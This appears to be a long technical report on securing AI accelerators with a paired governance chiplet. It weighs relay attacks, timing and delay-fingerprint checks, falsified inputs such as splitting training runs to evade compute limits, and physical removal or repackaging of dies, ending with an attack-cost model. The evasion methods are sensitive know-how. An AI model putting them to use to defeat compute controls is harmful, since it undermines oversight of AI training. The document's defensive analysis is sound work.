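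The vendors mostly replied that they had never promised to resist physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because such attacks were out of scope. Intel left its earlier exclusion unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), Nvidia said that physical controls, along with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its GPUs. Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to address. Whatever the right threat model for cloud computing, a governance chiplet can't treat physical attacks as out of scope, because its likely attacker owns the building where it is installed.

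Some users of confidential computing have since begun to check which machine produced an attestation. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it operates. A verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation, so an attestation relayed from another machine doesn't match. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) goes further by checking that the protected software is currently running on a known data-centre machine. For GPUs, a draft submitted in May 2026 to the IETF, the internet standards body, describes a joint attestation that binds a processor, a virtual machine and its Nvidia accelerators.

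These schemes identify one particular partner, which the pairing record already does for a compute die. They infer the partner's location by assuming that a trustworthy operator keeps the machine in a guarded place. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. When a hostile owner has both dies, the evidence about location has to come from the connection between them.

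### Making the relay carry the work

A relay is easy to run when the chiplet has little to send. Suppose the chiplet takes part only in the boot exchange and a renewal every ten seconds. If each renewal consists of a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte reply, the renewals average about 51 bits a second, which almost any connection can carry.

If the compute die instead accepts only work protected by the session key agreed at boot, the relay has to carry the work too. For an H100 with an interlock on both its PCIe and NVLink connections, that could reach 1,028 gigabytes (about 8 trillion bits) a second. A cluster training a large model depends on those links, so relaying its traffic to chiplets in another city would be very expensive.

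The defence is much weaker for work that stays inside the package. A model that fits in one accelerator's memory has to cross the link only once. Loading 80 gigabytes over an ordinary connection of 10 gigabits a second takes 64 seconds. After that, the relay could easily carry a chatbot's questions and answers, which are just text. Tying traffic to the session key therefore obstructs large training runs much more than it obstructs running a finished model.

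The key must also belong to the right partner. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding an attestation to an encrypted internet connection, and that none prevented relays. A client could verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one, because the protocol checks a server's software and not its location. A paired compute die avoids this mistake because it accepts only one public key and both signatures cover the values that produce the session key.

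*PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a key that two protected programs can derive only if they run on the same machine. One program encrypts a nonce with the key and the other decrypts it. If an attacker relays the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. This works because the key comes from hardware that both programs share. Two separate dies share no such hardware, and a chiplet removed from the package still has its stored key.

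### Timing the reply

No relay can send a signal faster than light, so a prompt reply limits how far away the chiplet can be. Cryptographers call this distance bounding. Signals in a cable travel at about 20 centimetres per nanosecond. If the relay adds a distance d in each direction, the extra delay is

2d / (20 cm per ns)

A detour of 10 centimetres each way adds 1 nanosecond to the exchange. Whether the compute die can detect this delay depends on how long the rest of the exchange takes and how much that time varies.

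The timed part should therefore involve almost no computation. After the boot exchange, both dies can derive two secret 128-bit strings, A and B, from the session key. The compute die then sends one random bit at a time. In round i, the chiplet returns bit i of A if the challenge was 0, or bit i of B if it was 1. A few logic gates can select the bit, so most of the delay comes from the wires and the circuits at each end.

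The table compares a direct exchange of one bit, assumed to take 4 nanoseconds, with a 20-microsecond handshake and the half-second signature of Parno's TPMs.

| Detour, each way | Added delay | Relative to 4 ns | Relative to 20 µs | Relative to 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 ns | 25% | 0.005% | 0.0000002% |
| 10 m | 100 ns | 25 times | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| 1 km | 10 µs | 2,500 times | 50% | 0.002% |
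| 100 km | 1 ms | 250,000 times | 50 times | 0.2% |

A fast bit exchange could detect a relay to a genuine chiplet on the same bench, which adds a nanosecond of delay. In a handshake lasting microseconds, ordinary timing variation would hide that delay, but the handshake could still detect a relay to another city.

An attacker can save time by guessing each challenge and querying the distant chiplet before the real challenge arrives. On average, half the guesses are right. When a guess is wrong, the chiplet returns a bit from the other string, which is still correct half the time. The attacker passes each round with probability 3/4, and all 128 rounds with probability (3/4)¹²⁸, or about 1 in 10¹⁶.

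Building a sufficiently steady clock and link is harder than designing the protocol. Ordinary links between dies buffer their data, which adds a variable delay, so the exchange would probably need its own wires. The compute die also needs a clock that the owner can't slow down. If it counted time with an external clock running a fifth too slow, it would record a 5-nanosecond reply as 4 nanoseconds. An oscillator on the die avoids relying on an external clock, but its speed changes with temperature and voltage, so the time limit needs some margin.

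Moving the chiplet by 1 centimetre adds only 0.1 nanoseconds to the round trip, which is within that margin. Timing can therefore show that the chiplet is close to the compute die, but not that the two are still in their original package.

### A delay fingerprint between dies

The compute die can also measure the connection itself. Small manufacturing differences make signals arrive slightly earlier or later on each wire, in a pattern that differs from package to package. *Know Time to Die* (Deric and Holcomb, 2022) uses this pattern as a physical unclonable function, the kind of manufacturing fingerprint that the iTrustlet also uses.

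The researchers tested it on Xilinx VU9P field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic users can reconfigure. Each VU9P has three dies on a silicon interposer, with 17,280 wires across each boundary. FPGAs also let them control the clocks, which users of other multi-die products can't do. They took most of the measurements on 20 FPGA instances rented from Amazon's cloud service.

One die sends a known pattern, and the receiving die samples it at slightly different times by shifting its clock in steps of about 14 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If the receiver samples too early, it misses a change from 0 to 1 and still reads 0. The wire's delay is the sampling time at which the receiver misses half of these changes. By repeating the test and interpolating between steps, the receiver can measure differences much smaller than 14 picoseconds. On one chip, the 288 tested wires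 had an average delay of 673 picoseconds.

These delays change with temperature and with the clock's own path, so Deric and Holcomb grouped the wires into 144 pairs, or cells. Each cell's output is the difference between its two delays, which cancels most of the disturbances that affect both wires. To compare two measurements, t and t′, they added up how much every cell had changed:

distance = Σ |D(t, s) − D(t′, s)|, for cells s = 1 to 144

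where D(t, s) is the output of cell s in measurement t. They made 10,000 random comparisons within packages and another 10,000 between packages.

| Comparison | Mean distance | Most extreme result |
|---|---|---|
| Same package, different measurements | 68 ps | Largest: 124 ps |
| Different packages | 848 ps | Smallest: 686 ps |

The two groups never overlapped. A threshold of 150.3 picoseconds would have classified every comparison correctly. To pass it, a substitute would have to match each cell to within about 1 picosecond on average, without the attacker seeing the reference measurements, which stay inside the receiving die. The circuit uses about 0.3% of the FPGA's logic. The research organisation MITRE helped fund the work and lists a patent on the method, granted in June 2026, in *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026).

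### How far the evidence goes

Deric and Holcomb give an error rate of 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴ at the 150.3-picosecond threshold, both for rejecting the right package and for accepting a wrong one. That rate is too low to measure, so they fitted a bell curve to each set of distances and calculated how much of each curve lay on the wrong side of the threshold. Real measurements often depart from a bell curve far from the mean, where this calculation is most sensitive.

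The published figures also don't quite reproduce the stated false rejection rate. For the same package, Deric and Holcomb report a fitted mean of 68.1 picoseconds and a standard deviation of 9.8, which puts the threshold about 8.4 standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve with those values gives a false rejection rate of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, ten million times the stated rate. That would still be negligible in practice, but the discrepancy shows that the exact exponent means little. Twenty chips form only 190 pairs, so the absence of errors, by itself, rules out only false acceptance rates above roughly 1% or 2%.

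The 848-picosecond average came from packages that differ in both dies and the interposer, and the experiment did not include swapping a die. An attacker who replaced the security chiplet would leave the original compute die in place, so the result would depend on how much of the variation comes from the chiplet.

Deric and Holcomb looked for the source of the variation by changing one part of the circuit at a time. Changing the clock's route had little effect, with a correlation of 0.869 between the old and new fingerprints. On the same wires, they then timed changes from 1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, which uses different transistors, and the correlation fell to 0.054. When they sent signals along the same wires in the opposite direction, it was 0.045. Most of the variation must therefore come from the transistors at the two ends of the wires, because these last two correlations should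 have stayed high if the interposer wires had supplied most of it.

That is encouraging for detecting a replacement chiplet, because removing the original chiplet also removes its transistors. If the chiplet supplies a share f of the variance and the rest stays the same, replacing it would give an average distance of about 848 × √f picoseconds. The distance would be 600 picoseconds if the chiplet supplied half the variance and 268 if it supplied a tenth. The average would fall to the threshold only if the chiplet's share were about 3%. This estimate assumes that the contributions are independent, and it still needs to be tested with an actual swap.

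The fingerprint is less suited to detecting the original chiplet on longer wires, since the same transistors would still be sending the signals. If the detour delayed both wires of a pair equally, the difference between them would not change. The compute die should therefore also check the total delay. In the experiment, heating the chip by about 25 °C increased that delay by 25 picoseconds, as much as an extra half centimetre of travel. A check with enough margin for temperature could probably still detect a detour of a centimetre or two. A relay with its own transmitter would be easier to detect, because its transistors would add their own variation.

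Deric and Holcomb didn't test physical probes either. They estimate that touching a wire with a sensitive probe would slow it by about 4%, or 27 picoseconds. Adding this to the normal distance of 68 picoseconds gives 95 picoseconds, well below the threshold for the whole package. They acknowledge that detecting probes may require a rule that looks for large changes in a few wires.

Designers would also need more evidence that the fingerprint stays stable in an accelerator. The measurements remained usable after the researchers corrected each wire for its own sensitivity to heat, but the FPGA's temperature reached only about 54 °C. Their ageing test found no effect but lasted only hours, while an accelerator may run hot for years. A die that wrongly rejected its own chiplet would become useless, so designers might first use the fingerprint to alert an inspector, and let a mismatch stop the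 accelerator only after longer trials.

The measured wires also have to be the ones that carry the workload's data. The prototype tested fewer than 2% of the wires between two dies, so an attacker might leave those alone and redirect others. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute propose a circuit called ChipletQuake that instead senses the electrical properties of the neighbouring dies and the interposer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *On-Chiplet Framework for Verifying Physical Security and Integrity of Adjacent Chiplets*.

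### InterPUF's fingerprint in the interposer

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) puts the fingerprint in the interposer instead. The design needs a reconfigurable interposer, whose switches can send signals along different routes. The interposer sends two signals along matching routes and records which arrives first. Each comparison gives one bit, and the interposer hashes the stable bits into a reference value. Each chiplet's record combines its identity with that value, so the chiplet should pass only on the interposer where the factory enrolled it.

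The evidence is much weaker than for the FPGA fingerprint. Tashdid and colleagues synthesised the logic to estimate its size and simulated the fingerprint on five chips, but they haven't built an FPGA or silicon version. In the simulation, repeated readings of a bit matched 98.2% of the time, and the chips differed from one another in 46.5% of their bits, close to the ideal of 50%. But a hash changes completely if one input bit is wrong. If each of 256 bits had an independent 98.2% chance of being right, all of them would be right less than 1% of the time. The design therefore depends on repeated readings and on discarding unstable bits, and testing whether these are enough requires hardware.

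InterPUF also has the timing problem from the table. Measuring the interposer takes about 2 nanoseconds, but proving the chiplet's identity takes another 5 to 30 microseconds because it uses a garbled circuit, as SAFE-SiP does. A relay to a chiplet 10 metres away would add only 0.1 microseconds. The fast measurement shows that the interposer's routes are intact, but not that the chiplet answering the slower protocol is attached to them.

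As with the active interposers described earlier, someone could also avoid InterPUF's check by moving the compute dies to an ordinary interposer. With Deric and Holcomb's method, the compute die can make the measurement itself and run only if the result is correct. Their method also works with a passive interposer, which has wires but no logic.

### False inputs to a chiplet in its proper place

A chiplet in its original package, with the right key and an intact link, can still approve forbidden work if its inputs are false. Timing and fingerprint checks won't detect this, because nobody has moved or replaced the chiplet. It may apply its rules correctly and sign an accurate report of the data it received.

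Researchers demonstrated two versions of this problem on server processors in September 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on the security processor that sets up memory protection in AMD's processors. The attack redirected the security processor's reads and writes away from the real memory. The security processor passed its start-up checks, but the memory protections remained uninitialised. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that made genuine Intel and AMD processors accept old data as current. Their memory encryption keeps data secret but can't show that it is current.

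A governance chiplet therefore needs evidence of where each measurement came from and when it was taken. If the chiplet limits the number of operations, the counter should be inside the compute die, next to the arithmetic circuits. The compute die can send its readings with the same session-key tags and running count as its other messages. To check whether a licence has expired, the chiplet can send a nonce to the licensing authority and receive a signed statement of the time, instead of relying on the owner's clock.

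Some measurements can't come with this kind of proof. A power or temperature sensor outside the dies measures whatever conditions the owner creates around it. Comparing several measurements makes deception harder, because the owner would have to falsify them consistently. For example, an accelerator that draws close to its maximum power while its counter shows almost no work is either faulty or under attack.

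An owner can also give a false description of authentic measurements. Suppose the rules limit a training run to 10²⁴ operations, and an owner divides a run of that size or larger into parts of 10²³ that appear to be separate jobs. The chiplet counts every operation correctly but applies the limit to each part separately. It could record a hash of the model at the end of every job and check whether a later job starts from the same model. However, the owner could evade this check by slightly changing one of the model's billions of numbers, which would produce a different hash.

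A stricter rule could require every model to have a known history. The chiplet would accept a new model only if it started from random numbers the chiplet could reproduce, and an existing model only if it came with a signed record of the operations already performed on it. It would treat any other model as having used up its allowance. This would prevent owners from hiding earlier training by altering a model slightly, but it would exclude legitimate models trained on older accelerators unless a regulator certified them.

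## Removing a die from an interposer, bridge or bonded stack

Checks on the link between two dies matter only if an attacker can separate the dies and still have a working accelerator. How hard that is depends on the joints between the dies and the materials around them. Manufacturers have studied the problem because they sometimes want to rework a package by removing a faulty die and fitting a good one. Their papers are the best evidence available, although manufacturers and attackers want different results.

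### An expendable chiplet

An attacker who only wants to get rid of the security chiplet can destroy it, as long as the compute dies survive, whereas a factory reworking the package wants every die to work afterwards. SMT007 Magazine (2026) describes precision milling, an industrial rework method in which a machine cuts a component away one layer at a time without heating it. This destroys the component, but a new one can be fitted in its place. When packaging engineers call a die impossible to rework, they may mean only that they can't fit a working replacement, so the label gives little assurance against an attacker who doesn't need one.

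Unless the attacker moves the compute dies elsewhere, the memory stacks and the wiring under the dies must survive too, because damage to either could leave an intact compute die without the data it needs.

Binding takes away much of this advantage. If the compute die must keep receiving responses generated with its own chiplet's key, an attacker who mills the chiplet away also destroys the key. They would have to extract the key first, or remove the chiplet in working order and reconnect it, which is closer to the task that factories find so difficult.

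### Chips soldered to a circuit board

A security chip is easiest to remove when it sits in its own package on the circuit board. The pitch of board-level solder joints, meaning the distance between the centres of neighbouring joints, can be a millimetre. Hou, Lee and colleagues used this pitch in the 91-millimetre-square trial packages they built at the chipmaker TSMC, described in *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*. At this pitch, a package of that size has room for about 8,000 solder balls.

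Soldering heat alone does not necessarily damage such a package. Hou and colleagues heated their samples five times to 245 °C and once to 260 °C, and found no defects under an electron microscope at the points of highest stress. Because these were mechanical samples, the researchers checked for cracks and did not show that the circuits still worked.

Workshops in China already remove large chips from circuit boards in quantity. In Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*, a factory manager reports dismantling more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in one month. Workers reportedly moved the processors and memory chips to new boards built for AI. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* describes a later production line with robotic arms and automated soldering. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair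 demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that one Shenzhen company repairs up to 500 data-centre accelerators a month. The repairs include board and memory faults, but the article doesn't describe anyone replacing a die inside a package.

Underfill, a glue that is usually an epoxy, makes board work harder. It flows into the gap under a component and sets around the solder joints. I-Connect007's *Knocking Down the Bone Pile* lists the risks of removing an underfilled component. The glue can pull copper pads off the board, and a twisting tool can damage neighbouring parts. Heat softens the glue, which can then push molten solder out of place or shift nearby components. Solvents and lasers avoid some of these problems but can cause other damage. Most of these risks are to the board, and a determined attacker can make a new one.

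### Dies on an interposer

Inside the package, the joints are smaller and much closer together. The best-documented case is a die soldered directly to an organic package substrate, the small circuit board at the base of the package. In *Electrically Testing Non-underfilled Flip Chip Assemblies*, Cloutier, Danovitch and Foisy studied dies with 436 to 10,900 joints at a pitch of 186 micrometres. They tested the dies without underfill because underfill makes removing and replacing a die "arduous if not impossible".

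Makers can't easily leave the underfill out. Silicon expands by about 2.5 parts per million for each degree, and an organic substrate by 17 to 20. As the largest of these dies, 21.3 millimetres across, cools from the solder's melting point of 217 °C to 25 °C, the substrate under it shrinks further than the die by

21.3 mm × 192 °C × (14.5 to 17.5) × 10⁻⁶ per °C ≈ 0.06 to 0.07 mm

The joints are only about 0.06 millimetres tall. Underfill spreads the strain from thermal expansion over the whole die so that the outermost joints don't crack. Companies have successfully reworked older modules that had no underfill, but those modules had ceramic substrates, which expand much less, and softer solder containing lead.

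Force can damage solder joints even below the solder's melting point. The solder Cloutier and colleagues used gives way at about 48 megapascals at room temperature, but at only about 12 megapascals at 120 °C. When they pressed straight down on the dies, the joints lost less than 10 micrometres in height, but when they tilted the press by about 3.5 degrees, heights changed by roughly 10 to 60 micrometres and some joints showed cracks. Hard underfill would resist such movement, but an attacker who softened it with heat would lose that support under every nearby die.

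An interposer leaves much less room for alignment error. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues) gives a microbump pitch of about 30 to 60 micrometres for CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting dies on an interposer. A shift that only stretched the larger joints could connect a microbump to its neighbour. *Chiplet Design and Heterogeneous Integration Packaging* (Lau) describes a Xilinx FPGA in which each die has more than 50,000 microbumps at a pitch of 45 micrometres, and the interposer carries more than 200,000. A security chiplet could be much smaller, and one measuring 2 by 2 millimetres would have room for about 2,000 microbumps at the same pitch.

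A silicon interposer expands at the same rate as the dies, which reduces the strain on the microbumps. But the interposer sits on an organic substrate, so the package still bends when heated. One of Hou and colleagues' trial packages was warped by 65 micrometres at room temperature and about 150 at 240 °C. A large compute die spans much more of that curve than a small chiplet does.

The maker then fills the gaps between the dies with moulding compound, a hard plastic. Hunt, Bader and colleagues (2021), of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, report in *Methods to Enable Fault Isolation on 2.5D Molded Interposer Packages* that this overmould steadies the joints around the edges and corners of each die and keeps out moisture. They needed to remove it to look for faults, found it difficult to do so without damaging the metal underneath, and used a plasma process instead of cutting. An attacker would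 also need the package to go back into service for years, which a fault-finding laboratory does not.

Fitting a replacement means cleaning thousands of tiny pads, placing the new chiplet accurately, and getting fresh underfill beneath it. NASA notes that trapped voids become a problem for underfill at a pitch of about 100 micrometres and get worse towards 50. Factories would prefer to swap dies before the underfill sets, and *Multi-chip Module With Rework Capability* (Gaynes, Gelorme and Nah, 2016) proposed curing it only partly so that a faulty die could still be removed. A maker who wanted to keep the chiplet in place would make sure that the underfill in every package was fully cured before the package left the plant.

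### Dies joined by a bridge

A bridge has similar microbumps, but only where two dies need dense wiring. Hu and colleagues used TSMC's version, CoWoS-L, to embed more than ten small silicon bridges in a moulded interposer under three logic dies and eight memory stacks. Nvidia uses CoWoS-L for its B300 accelerator, according to TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*. Intel sets its bridges into the organic substrate instead of a moulded interposer.

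Intel's bridges have a pitch of 45 micrometres in its Granite Rapids server processors, according to Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*. Intel has validated about 35 micrometres on a newer design and is testing 25. Below 25 micrometres, each joint contains so little solder that short circuits and missing connections become much more likely, even on a factory line that places new dies on clean surfaces.

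A bridge makes it harder to fit a replacement chiplet, though not to destroy the original. A die that spans a bridge has fine joints over the bridge and coarser ones elsewhere. One Intel test package combined pitches of 110, 55 and 36 micrometres, and the joints at every pitch have to meet their pads at the same time. The dies in Intel's version also sit on organic material that expands much more than they do when heated. An attacker who damages the bridge while removing the chiplet can't simply replace the bridge, because it is buried in the substrate or the moulding compound.

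### Hybrid-bonded stacks

Hybrid bonding joins two surfaces directly, with no solder to melt and no gap for underfill. The maker polishes the surfaces extremely flat, cleans and activates them, and presses them together at room temperature so the insulating layers stick. Heating (annealing) then makes that bond permanent and joins the copper pads. The pitch of the pads can be below 1 micrometre, according to Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration*. A 1-micrometre pitch leaves room for a million connections per square millimetre. The programme of the packaging conference ECTC (2023) lists a TSMC paper on bonds less than half a micrometre apart.

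Adeia, which sells the technology, reports that it can remove and replace a die after the surfaces first stick, but only before annealing. A technician starts the separation with a thin blade, or glues a metal stud to the die and pulls. Replacement dies had electrical yields of about 95 to 100%, similar to those of first-time bonding. The bond keeps strengthening at room temperature, so removal works only for about seven days. Storage at −20 °C extends this limit to a month or more.

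These figures come from a sales document that doesn't give the number of dies tested or their sizes. Even if they are accurate, the method wouldn't help an accelerator's owner, who would receive the package after annealing. A dishonest employee at the packaging plant could use it to swap a chiplet, but the plant should write the pairing record only after the final test, when the bond is already permanent.

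Adeia says that nobody can separate an annealed stack without damaging the components. If so, an attacker can't take the chiplet off intact for a relay, but might still grind it away, since they may be willing to damage one of the two components.

| Joint type | Pitch | Room for joints per mm² | Around the joints | Fitting a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package on a board | About 1 mm | 1 | Often air, sometimes underfill | Routine, but harder with underfill |
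| Die on an organic substrate | 186 µm | 29 | Underfill | Very difficult once the underfill has set |
| Die on an interposer | 30–60 µm | 280–1,100 | Underfill and moulding compound | Harder still: thousands of fine pads to clean |
| Die over a bridge | 45 µm, moving to 35 or less | 490–820 | Underfill, with the bridge itself buried | As for an interposer, with mixed joint sizes |
| Hybrid-bonded stack | Below 1 µm in the finest designs | Over 1,000,000 | No gap | Shown only before annealing |

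### Memory pried off decoy processors

Smuggling is the closest thing to a real example of dies being removed from packages in quantity. US rules ban exporting high-bandwidth memory to China on its own but allow it in a package with a sufficiently weak processor. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that a design company was having Samsung memory packaged next to a cheap logic die and shipping the packages to China. Buyers could then melt the solder and recover the memory.

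Somebody was separating dies and reusing the valuable ones, but SemiAnalysis believes that the packages were made to be easy to take apart, perhaps with weak solder that melts at a low temperature. It presents this as a guess and doesn't report examining a package. If the guess is right, the case shows that a cooperative manufacturer can make removal easy, but it is weak evidence about how hard removal would be if the manufacturer wanted the dies to stay together.

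The practice was still going on in November 2026. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* describes workshops in Shenzhen that heat the packages and pry off the memory. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026), which summarises other reports, says many of these attempts fail but gives no rate. Frequent failures in packages designed for easy removal would suggest even worse results for ordinary ones, but nobody can estimate how much worse without a failure rate or a description of the underfill.

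The memory is also the part that the smugglers want to keep. One unrepairable defect in any of its dies can ruin a whole stack, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. Someone removing a security chiplet would have an easier task in one respect, because they could sacrifice the chiplet, but they would still have to keep heat and force away from the memory stacks beside it. Their task would be harder in another respect, because the smugglers can throw away everything except the memory.

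### Remove, disable, replace or move

An attacker may find it simpler to leave the security chiplet in place and destroy its circuits or cut its connections. This avoids melting any solder and leaves most of the moulding compound intact, so it is probably safer for the compute dies. The package would also still appear to contain a chiplet, which matters to an owner who wants to hide the tampering from inspectors. X-rays can reveal some physical damage. Cloutier and colleagues used an X-ray scanner with half-micrometre resolution to examine joints without cutting the package open. But an inspector might not see that a chiplet had failed electrically, and would do better to send it a challenge and check the response.

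If the compute die stops working without the security chiplet, an attacker gains nothing by only removing or disabling the chiplet. The attacker might then try a replacement, but it would need the original's key. The attacker could also reconnect the original over a longer path. How hard this is depends on how many wires the compute die needs. A slow management link might need only a handful, while an interlock on the data path could need hundreds or more. For comparison, one HBM3E memory stack connects to its processor through over a thousand wires, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. The attacker would have to make the chiplet's connections at microbump pitch, and the delay measurements described earlier might still expose the change.

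The last option is to leave the security chiplet behind and move the compute dies to a new package. As with the active interposers described earlier, this works only if the protection is in the old package rather than in the compute dies themselves. A compute die with a pairing record stays inactive in the new package.

Moving a compute die also involves many more joints than replacing a small chiplet. Suppose that each new joint had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, that the failures were independent, and that every joint was essential. A chiplet with 2,000 joints would work about 82% of the time, because

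(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

For a die with 50,000 joints, the same calculation gives a success rate below 1%. Reaching 90% would require a failure rate of about one joint in 500,000. The actual odds are better, because a die can lose some of the many joints that carry power in parallel and because failures tend to cluster. Repackaging a compute die still needs near-factory quality, whereas someone with 20 spare accelerators might accept a poor success rate for replacing a chiplet.

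### Giving old dies a new package

Companies extract and repackage dies commercially. Global Circuit Innovations (GCI) supplies chips that the original makers have stopped producing or that must work at very high temperatures. Spory's *Increased High-Temperature Reliability and Package Hardening of Commercial Integrated Circuits* describes how GCI takes the die out of a plastic package, replates its contact pads and mounts it in a ceramic package. In GCI's tests, the new wire connections were stronger after 2,000 hours at 250 °C than the original connections were when the chips arrived.

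Die extraction and repackaging is a well-established business. GCI/Force's *Advances in Die Extraction and Re-Packaging for Obsolete Semiconductors* reports that more than 100,000 repackaged chips are in use and that samples passed US military qualification tests. Spory calls the process high-yield but gives no percentage. Inknowvation's *Integrated Circuit IC Die Extraction Reassembly Automation*, which describes a 2019 US Air Force award, still lists better yields among the objectives.

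These chips are a poor guide to accelerators, however. Thin wires connect pads around the edge of the die to the package. The die has no underfilled solder joints beneath it, and its new package needs nothing like an interposer. Two of the parts in the Air Force tests came from packages with 28 and 160 pins. A technician can check each connection on a 28-pin chip, but could hardly do that for 50,000 microbumps.

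Soldered dies need more work. *Die Extraction and Reassembly*, from the extraction company i3 Electronics, shows that the old bumps have to come off before anyone can reuse the die. *Flip Chip Packaging Rework*, an IBM patent by Arvin, McLaughlin and colleagues (2021), describes how to strip the solder and the metal layers under it one at a time and build new bumps. A factory can do this for individual dies by setting them into an artificial wafer and running it through ordinary wafer equipment. It can also add a wiring layer that moves the contacts to new positions, which would help someone fit a die into a package its maker never intended. The patent describes a plausible method but doesn't show how often it succeeds. The method is mainly meant to rescue good parts that a factory would otherwise scrap, and those parts may never have spent years in service under hardened underfill.

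Reused parts may also be less reliable. *Rework*, the chipmaker Microchip's guidance for small chips soldered directly to boards, advises against putting a removed part into a finished product. An attacker can still do so, but in a cluster with thousands of unreliable accelerators, failures would keep interrupting training runs.

The new package then needs an interposer that matches every contact on the compute die. The attacker would have to obtain the layout or work it out from a dismantled accelerator. They would also need memory stacks and a production line that can place large dies at microbump pitch. LaPedus reports in *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies* that high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's CoWoS capacity are in tight supply. TSMC would presumably question a delivery of used Nvidia dies.

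A large state could find advanced packaging elsewhere. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained 2.9 million compute dies from TSMC despite sanctions, enough for about 1.85 million accelerators of two types. Unless most of those dies went unused, Huawei must have had access to advanced packaging on a very large scale. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes another Chinese company's work on stacked packages. Those packaging lines start with new dies, and reclaimed dies would be harder to use. The need for packaging equipment would probably stop most companies, but it would not stop a government that already has the equipment.

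### The security circuits underneath or on top

Where a maker puts the security circuits affects which of these attacks is easiest. The maker could put them in a bridge under the compute dies, which an attacker couldn't lift out without first lifting the dies above it. Today's bridges mostly contain wiring and capacitors, but Ahmad and colleagues report that Intel plans active bridges, which contain working circuits, and that TSMC is further along with its own version. Newer Intel bridges also carry power up to the dies. If the compute dies depended on that power, anyone disabling the security circuits would have to leave the supply intact.

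A security bridge stays behind when the attacker moves the compute dies, so it needs the pairing record as much as a separate chiplet does. It would also be harder for inspectors to examine after assembly than a separate chiplet, and its dense wiring and power connections make its design more complicated to publish and check than a small chiplet's.

The other option is to bond the chiplet directly onto a compute die, so that moving the die also moves the chiplet. Replacing the chiplet would require a new hybrid bond on a surface the attacker had just damaged, and Adeia warns that even one particle about a micrometre across can leave a void that breaks the electrical connection. But a chiplet on top is easy to reach once the lid is off. Spory reports that GCI routinely thins working dies to 75 micrometres, and sometimes to 50, so grinding the back of a die doesn't necessarily destroy it. A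 compute die with a chiplet bonded to its back would probably be thin already, because the connections have to pass through its silicon. An attacker grinding away the chiplet would then have to stop within a few tens of micrometres, but die-thinning machines already work to about that precision.

| Attack | Security circuits in a bridge under the compute dies | Chiplet bonded on top of a compute die |
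|---|---|---|
| Remove | Much harder: the compute dies have to come off first | Harder: possible only by destroying the chiplet, very close to the compute die |
| Disable in place | Harder: the circuits are buried | Little harder: the chiplet is exposed once the lid is off |
| Replace | Much harder: the attacker has to rebuild the package | Much harder: the surface has to be fit for a new hybrid bond |
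| Move the compute dies | No harder: the bridge stays behind | Pointless unless the attacker also destroys or disables the chiplet |

A third arrangement bonds the compute die on top of the security die, so that all power and data pass through the security die. Grinding away the security die would cut off the compute die, and a replacement would need millions of good connections if the pitch were near 1 micrometre. This is probably the strongest physical arrangement of the three. However, the security die would have to be large enough to support and supply the compute die, and it would carry all of the accelerator's traffic. It would then resemble an input/output die rather than a small, simple chiplet that outsiders could inspect.

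## What an attack costs per working accelerator

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, so the binding's practical strength depends on how much it raises an attacker's cost for each accelerator that still works after the attack.

Suppose an attacker tries to modify N accelerators. Each has a value V, usually its purchase price, and needs labour and materials costing c. Working out the method costs F, which the attacker pays once. If a fraction y of the attempts succeed, the attacker spends N(V + c) + F in total and ends up with Ny working accelerators. Each of those costs

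(V + c)/y + F/(N y)

Petrie and Aarne mention similar variables when they discuss whether hardware attacks could scale, but they don't give values. Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of defeating a pairing between a compute die and a security chiplet. The two cases below therefore use guessed inputs, and they are more useful for showing which inputs matter than for predicting a price.

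### An easy attack and a hard one

Both cases assume an attacker who tries to modify 10,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each. In the easy case, the attacker only has to change something on the circuit board, as they might if the security function were on a plug-in module. In the hard case, they have to work inside the package. The $50 million development budget for the hard case would pay 80 specialists $250,000 a year for two years, with $10 million left for equipment and accelerators to practise on.

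| | Easy: board-level change | Hard: package-level change |
|---|---|---|
| Work per accelerator, c | $500 | $2,000 |
| Success rate, y | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Development cost, F | $5 million | $50 million |
| Value of the working accelerator | $30,000 | $30,000 |
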